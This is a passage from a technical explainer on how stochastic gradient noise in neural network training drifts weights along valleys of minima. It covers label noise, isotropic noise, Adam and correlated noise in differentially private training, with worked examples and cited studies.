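Large language models usually see most of their training text about once, which removes several of these complications. Every batch contains new examples, so the noise around the expected loss has covariance G/b. This noise is nearly independent between steps, without the negative correlations that repeated epochs cause. G also stays well above zero, because nobody can predict the next word of a new text with certainty.

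A bigger problem is that training may end before the weights reach the stationary covariance. A direction with curvature h needs roughly 3/(ηh) steps to settle, and stability requires the largest curvature, h_max, to be below 2/η. In a run of 100,000 steps at a constant step size, directions with curvature below about 1/67,000 of the stability limit therefore don't settle. Language models usually train with Adam, for which the same argument applies after rescaling the parameters. The step size also usually falls during training, which slows relaxation. In the directions that don't settle, the spread depends on G and the length of the run. If G is roughly proportional to H, the spread is larger along the steeper of these directions, which is the pattern Feng and Tu found.

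It is less clear whether G is proportional to H for language models, because each training example is a whole sequence of tokens. If the model's predictions are correct, the gradients from different tokens are uncorrelated and G equals H. But if the model is wrong in a consistent way throughout a document, those gradients can add up and make G larger than H.

There is little direct evidence from transformers. Kühn and Rosenow cite a 2019 study by Guodong Zhang and colleagues that found a reasonably good match between curvature and gradient variance in a transformer, and a closer match in a convolutional network. The small sentiment classifier described earlier showed little overlap between the lower-ranked eigenvectors of the two matrices. Zhang, Yang and Tu expect their power laws to extend to transformers, with different exponents in different layers, but they measured these laws only in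 image classifiers.

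## Label noise, isotropic noise and the minima they select

The minima of a large network often form connected sets, with no curvature along the set. Gradient noise can move the weights slowly along such a set even though the noise has zero mean. The direction of this movement depends on both G and H, so the noise affects which minimum SGD finds as well as how far the weights stray from it.

### Why zero-mean noise causes a drift

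The loss L(x, y) = ½h(x)y², with h(x) > 0, has a minimum at every point where y = 0. These minima form a valley along the x-axis, and the curvature across the valley is h(x). The gradient along the valley is ½h′(x)y². Because it depends on y², a displacement to either side pushes x towards smaller h. If y fluctuates with variance Σ, x drifts at an average rate of −½h′(x)Σ.

With many parameters, we expand the gradient at a displacement δ from a minimum to second order. The term Hδ averages to zero. The next term contains the third derivatives of the loss, and its average gives a drift of

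−½∇tr(HΣ),

where we hold Σ fixed and differentiate only H. In the bus example, the same term shifted the average of the iterates away from the minimum, but curvature limited the shift. Along a valley nothing pulls the iterates back, so the drift accumulates. It is slow, because Σ is proportional to η/b and each step multiplies the drift by another factor of η. SGD reaches the valley in about 1/η steps but needs about 1/η² steps to move an appreciable distance along it.

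The drift comes from differentiating tr(HΣ) with Σ held fixed. If we differentiated Σ as well, the trace identity tr(HΣ) = (η/2b)tr(G) would make the drift −(η/4b)∇tr(G), which is zero for noise with a constant covariance. But in the example, constant noise in y moves x. Because Σ is held fixed, the drift is generally not the gradient of any function. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) gives an example in which mini-batch SGD cycles forever.

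### Label noise lowers the trace of H

When a network fits every training example exactly, the mini-batch noise and the drift both vanish at the minimum. We can restore both by adding a fresh random error, with mean zero and variance σ², to each label every time SGD uses it.

Suppose the loss for one example is ½(f − y)², where f is the network's output. At an exact fit the residuals are zero, so H is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over the examples. A label error ε changes that example's gradient by −ε∇f, so the noise has covariance

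G = σ²H.

The Lyapunov equation then gives a variance of ησ²/(2b) in every curved direction, and the drift is

−(ησ²/4b)∇tr(H).

SGD with label noise therefore behaves as if the loss included a penalty of (ησ²/4b)tr(H). There is no noise along the valley, so over long periods the movement is nearly deterministic. With η = 0.01, b = 10 and σ = 1, SGD takes 400,000 steps to move one unit along a valley where tr(H) has a slope of 1, while fluctuations in a direction with curvature 1 settle within a few hundred steps.

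Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, were the first to prove a result of this kind. They showed that an exact fit attracts SGD with label noise only if, among exact fits, it locally minimises the average squared norm of ∇f, which is tr(H) here. Their analysis covers only about η^(−1.6) steps, in which the weights move a distance of order η^0.4. Damian and colleagues proved that SGD gets close to a stationary point of the penalised loss. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, then described the whole path over 1/η² steps, for any noise covariance.

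Blanc and colleagues also point out that SGD with label noise of ±δ is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset containing two copies of each example, with labels y + δ and y − δ. No model can fit both copies, so we should expect a similar drift without artificial noise whenever the labels are hard to predict.

### Isotropic noise lowers the log-determinant

Now suppose G = σ²I at every point. The variance in a direction with curvature h is (ησ²/2b)/h, so steep directions contribute less to the drift than they do under label noise. Since h′/h is the derivative of log h, the drift becomes

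−(ησ²/4b)∇log det H,

where the determinant includes only the curved directions.

Isotropic noise also acts along the valley, where it causes a random walk. The walk and the drift both take about 1/η² steps to cover an appreciable distance, so the iterates never settle at the point with the lowest determinant. In a valley of finite length, the time they spend near each point is proportional to det(H)^(−1/2), however strong the noise is. We can check this without the drift formula. With small steps and isotropic noise, the stationary density is proportional to exp(−L/T) for some constant T, and integrating it across the valley gives the same power of the determinant. (The corollary for isotropic noise in Li and colleagues gives a drift twice as strong, but their main theorem gives the value used here, which is the only one that passes this check.)

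### Two minima compared

The table compares two minima in the same valley, one with curvatures 9 and 1 and the other with curvatures 4 and 4. It shows the quantity that each kind of noise lowers, in units of ησ²/(4b). At larger step sizes, the exact stationary variance replaces the small-step one, which multiplies the drift in each direction by 1/(1 − ηh/2).

| Noise | Step size | Curvatures 9 and 1 | Curvatures 4 and 4 | Lower at |
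|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | small | 10 | 8 | 4 and 4 |
| Isotropic | small | 2.20 | 2.77 | 9 and 1 |
| Label noise | 0.2 | 24.1 | 10.2 | 4 and 4 |
| Isotropic | 0.2 | 4.61 | 3.79 | 4 and 4 |

With small steps, label noise favours minima where the Hessian has a small trace, while isotropic noise favours those where it has a small log-determinant. Halving a curvature of 1 lowers the log-determinant as much as halving a curvature of 9, but halving the 9 lowers the trace nine times as much. Under isotropic noise, the iterates are only a third more likely to be in a stretch around the minimum with curvatures 9 and 1 than in an equally long stretch around the other.

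A larger step size penalises steep directions more. Damian and colleagues derive this for label noise and show that the penalty approaches a multiple of the largest curvature as the step size nears the stability limit. For a curvature of 9, that limit is 0.222. Under isotropic noise, the same correction reverses which minimum SGD favours at a step size of about 0.16. The measure of flatness therefore depends on both the noise and the step size.

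### Recovering a sparse solution

Lowering tr(H) can help a model generalise. Li and colleagues study linear regression with each coefficient written as wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ². If the inputs are all ±1, tr(H) is proportional to the sum of uⱼ² + vⱼ². For a given wⱼ, the minimum of uⱼ² + vⱼ² is |wⱼ|, so label noise leads SGD to the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. The lasso, a standard method for finding sparse solutions, penalises the same sum.

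They prove that if k of the d true coefficients are non-zero, about k log d examples are enough for training with label noise to recover them from almost any starting point. Gradient descent without noise needs a number of examples proportional to d if it starts from large weights, because the weights then hardly move relative to their size and the model behaves like ordinary linear regression. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) find that label noise also moves two-layer linear networks out of this "lazy" regime, in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*.

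*Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) compares label noise with Gaussian noise in a model whose coefficients are vⱼ². In the experiment, 5 of the 100 true coefficients are 1 and the rest are 0, there are 40 training examples, and every vⱼ starts at 1. Training with label noise recovered the true coefficients within 300,000 steps, and training with simulated mini-batch noise also reached a good solution. Isotropic Gaussian noise failed at every strength tested, even with four times as many steps, and eventually made the parameters diverge.

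They explain the difference with a one-parameter random walk that multiplies v by 1 + η or 1 − η with equal probability. The average of v never changes, but a typical path shrinks towards zero because the steps get smaller as v does. With η = 0.1 and a start at 1, the median after 1,000 steps is about 0.007. Label noise acts on each vⱼ in a similar way, while Gaussian noise has the same strength at every value of vⱼ, including zero.

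HaoChen and colleagues also prove that Gaussian noise has no proper stationary distribution in this model when all the true coefficients are zero and n is at most d/3, with probability at least 0.9 over the data. A heuristic explanation is that the density det(H)^(−1/2) falls as r^(−n) at distance r from the origin, but the set of exact fits has d − n dimensions, so its volume near that distance grows as r^(d−n−1). With d = 100 and n = 40, the density falls as r^(−40) while the volume grows as r^59. The flattest solution is at the origin, but far more poor solutions lie further away.

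### Label noise in neural networks

Blanc and colleagues tested label noise by training a model to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 random linear measurements, starting from the identity matrix. Training error went to zero with and without label noise. Test error stayed large without the noise and went to zero with it, though only after many more steps. In this model, tr(H) is proportional, on average over the measurements, to the sum of the matrix's singular values, which tends to be small for low-rank matrices. They also fitted a two-layer network to 12 points on a plane. Different starting weights gave different curves through the points when there was no label noise. Adding it made the curves simpler, and in one comparison the curve's length fell from about 5.2 to 4.3.

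Damian and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 from two deliberately poor starting points. Both fitted all the training data, but their test accuracies were only 76% and 48%. They produced the worse one by first making the network memorise random labels. They then continued training with batches of 256, replacing each label at random with probability 20%. From the better starting point, the network reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD started from random weights, and from the worse one it came within 1%. Test accuracy rose as tr(H) fell, and larger step sizes had a stronger effect.

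But random label flips also change the average labels. In binary classification with 20% flips, the best prediction gives the original label a probability of 0.8, while without flips the loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 1. The old minima are no longer minima, so the network would move even without noise. To measure the effect of noise alone, we would need a run with the averaged labels and no random flips for comparison. The theory for squared loss doesn't have this problem, because its label errors average to zero.

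HaoChen and colleagues' test on CIFAR-100 has the same limitation. They trained VGG-19, another convolutional network, with batches of 26 or 256. Adding label noise to the large-batch runs raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points, to the level of the small-batch runs. The best Gaussian noise raised it by about 2 points. Their label noise combined random errors in the output gradients with label flips, whose probability started at 10%.

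### Replacing mini-batch noise with Gaussian noise

We can also keep the labels fixed and change only the noise. In *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained a network with 11,330 parameters on 1,000 correctly labelled and 200 randomly labelled images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. After 3,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent, the network fitted every training label but generalised poorly. They then continued training from this minimum with different kinds of noise.

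Mini-batch noise with batches of 20 moved the network to a flatter minimum with better test accuracy. So did Gaussian noise along the 20 leading eigenvectors of G, along the 20 leading eigenvectors of H, or along the steepest direction alone. Isotropic noise left the network near the original minimum, even at the best strength tried. Noise that matched the mini-batch variance of each parameter but had no correlations between parameters also failed to move the network to a flatter minimum, so matching the diagonal of G isn't enough.

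Their explanation is that just after the noise starts, the expected loss rises at a rate proportional to tr(HG), so noise along steep directions raises it fastest. This applies only until the fluctuations settle. After that, the excess loss depends only on the total noise.

Much of the contrast may arise because little of the isotropic noise falls in the curved directions. The 140th largest curvature in this network was about 1% of the largest. Spreading the same total noise evenly over 11,330 directions puts about 1% of it in the 140 most curved. In a simple case with 140 equally curved directions and no curvature elsewhere, the drift would be about 1% as strong as with noise proportional to H. The experiment therefore shows that the shape of the noise matters when the total is fixed, but it doesn't isolate the difference between lowering the trace and lowering the log-determinant.

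Wu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*, replaced mini-batch noise with Gaussian noise of the same full covariance. To avoid storing the covariance matrix, they multiplied each example's loss by a random weight and took the gradient of the total. With suitable Gaussian weights, this noise has exactly the mini-batch covariance at every position. They tested it on a small convolutional network with 1,000 FashionMNIST images, VGG-11 with 25,000 SVHN images, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In all three, the Gaussian version reached about the same test accuracy as SGD. Other distributions with the same or nearly the same covariance worked too.

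We would expect this from the theory, because the stationary covariance depends on the noise only through G, and the drift depends on the noise only through the stationary covariance. Wu and colleagues also used random weights to add noise to large batches. On ResNet-18 with the usual training methods, this made large-batch training generalise as well as small-batch training.

### When the noise leads to sharper minima

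Under squared loss, G is no longer proportional to H if the labels for some outputs are noisier than others. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) show in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* that SGD can then drift towards sharper minima. They study deep linear networks and assume that SGD selects the minimum with the lowest total gradient noise, tr(G), rather than the lowest tr(H).

In the smallest useful case, we can check this assumption against the drift formula. Let the input x have variance 1, and let the network predict u₁wx and u₂wx for two outputs whose true means are x and 0. Any non-zero w gives a minimum, with u₁ = 1/w and u₂ = 0. If the label noise has variances s₁ and s₂,

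tr(H) = 2w² + 1/w² and tr(G) = (s₁ + s₂)w² + s₁/w².

Solving the Lyapunov equation here gives a drift of exactly −(η/4b)∇tr(G), as Xu and colleagues assume. If s₁ = s₂, SGD ends at w² = 0.71, where tr(H) is lowest, at 2.83. If s₁ = 0.01 and s₂ = 1, it ends at w² = 0.10, where tr(H) is 10.2. A small w reduces the noise in the gradient for u₂, but u₁ must then be large, which makes the minimum sharp. As s₁ approaches zero, the sharpness grows without limit.

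The assumption fails for isotropic noise, which causes drift even though tr(G) is constant. Still, Xu and colleagues found the predicted pattern in nonlinear networks, including recurrent networks and transformers, with both squared loss and cross-entropy. tr(H) increased as they distributed the label noise more unevenly. Switching to full-batch gradients stopped the increase, which is good evidence that the noise caused it.

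A flatter minimum found by SGD may generalise worse than a sharper one. In the sparse regression model, suppose instead that all 100 true coefficients equal 1 and there are 40 examples. The exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients generally has at most 40 non-zero coefficients. The 60 or more zero coefficients contribute at least 60 to the squared error, and errors in the others add to it. Gradient descent from large equal weights finds the fit with the smallest sum of squares. This minimum is much sharper, but its expected squared error is only 60. Label noise helped in the earlier experiment because the true coefficients were sparse.

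The optimiser also affects which measure of sharpness the noise lowers. Under label noise, Adam's stationary covariance is proportional to its preconditioner, which is proportional to diag(H)^(−1/2). Since the derivative of √h is h′/(2√h), the drift lowers the sum of the square roots of the diagonal entries of H. If the steep directions of the two minima in the table lie along single parameters, this sum is 4 for both, so Adam would not favour either. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, prove that Adam lowers this sum and show that in sparse regression it recovers the true coefficients from less data than SGD. When each coefficient is written as wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², the sum becomes proportional to Σⱼ√|wⱼ|, so Adam favours sparse solutions more strongly than SGD does. Adam had no such advantage in deep matrix factorisation, where the aim is a matrix of low rank.

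### Noise that cancels over time

Isotropic noise lowers the log-determinant only if it is independent between steps. Suppose we instead add noise to the weights at each step and remove it at the next. This is equivalent to leaving the weights unperturbed and computing each gradient at θ + ε, where ε is drawn anew at every step. If ε has variance τ² in every direction, the spread no longer depends on H, so the average gradient gains a term of ½τ²∇tr(H), as it would with label noise.

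*Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) credits Antonio Orvieto and colleagues with results on both cancelling noise and noisy weights. The same calculation applies to zeroth-order methods, which estimate a gradient from the loss at randomly perturbed weights. These methods can fine-tune language models with less memory because they don't use backpropagation. On average, they follow the gradient of a loss smoothed over the perturbations. The smoothed loss is approximately L + ½τ²tr(H), which is consistent with the title of *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (2025).

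Correlating the noise over time is especially useful in private training. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the distribution of a trained model. The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, limits the size of each example's gradient and adds independent Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients. If this noise has variance σ² per parameter in the averaged gradient, it raises the loss by (η/4)σ²d, and every direction contributes equally, even almost flat ones.

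Negative correlation can reduce this cost. Suppose each step adds fresh noise and subtracts a fraction a of the previous step's fresh noise. An observer who sees all the noisy gradients can partly undo the subtraction by combining them. If each example appears in only one batch, keeping the same privacy guarantee requires multiplying the variance of the fresh noise by 1/(1 − a²). Including this increase, the variance of the iterates changes by a factor of

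(1 − 2a(1 − ηh) + a²)/(1 − a²).

With a = ½, the factor is 0.35 for ηh = 0.01, exactly 1 for ηh = 0.5, and 1.67 for ηh = 1. In flat directions, displacements last long enough for later steps to cancel much of the noise. In the steepest directions, a displacement decays before later steps can cancel it, so only the extra noise remains. The best a for a single direction reduces the variance to a fraction of about √(2ηh). At ηh = 0.01, this fraction is 14% and requires a = 0.87.

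Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning*, analyse noise with any pattern of correlation over time. They prove that correlated noise can beat DP-SGD in linear regression, by an amount that depends on the condition number and the effective dimension, tr(H) divided by the largest curvature. A small effective dimension means that most directions are much flatter than the steepest, which is where the one-step example gains most. They also give a formula for nearly optimal correlations, which avoids an optimisation whose computation grows as the cube of the problem size. In private deep learning experiments, their method matched or outperformed earlier ones.

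The correlation also changes which minimum the noise drives the iterates towards. For small ηh, the variance of the iterates has one part proportional to 1/h and another that is equal in all directions. Subtraction multiplies the first part by (1 − a)/(1 + a). The drift therefore lowers a mixture of the log-determinant and the trace.

### Choosing the noise from H and G

If G is close to zero, SGD hardly moves along the valley. Changing the batch size won't help much, but adding label noise will. Label noise raises the training loss by a predictable amount, (ησ²/4b)tr(H), which equals the penalty it imposes. Lowering the step size at the end of training removes this extra loss but leaves the weights in the part of the valley the noise moved them to.

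The run must be long enough, though, because label noise takes 4b/(η²σ²) steps to move the weights as far as gradient flow on tr(H) would in one unit of time. With b = 256, η = 0.1 and σ² = 0.1, that is about a million steps. Momentum with m = 0.9 makes both the penalty and the effective step ten times as large, which reduces the number to about 10,000. For shorter runs, perturbing the weights before computing each gradient may be better, since we can then choose the strength of the penalty without changing η or b.

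Comparing G with H also shows whether the existing noise is likely to lower the trace of H, which requires the two matrices to be nearly proportional in the curved directions. If they aren't, we can solve the Lyapunov equation in the basis of H's leading eigenvectors and calculate how tr(HΣ) changes along the valley with Σ held fixed. When uneven label noise causes the mismatch, weighted least squares makes G equal to the Hessian of the weighted loss, provided the noise in different outputs is uncorrelated. The drift then lowers the trace of this new Hessian, which differs from the trace of the original H.

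These calculations predict where SGD will go, but not whether the minimum there generalises well. The sparse and dense regressions had the same model and kind of noise, yet the noise helped in one and hurt in the other, so we still need validation data to decide how much noise to add. In private training, measuring H on the private examples would use part of the privacy budget. Curvature measured on similar public data could guide the choice of correlation without using any of that budget.
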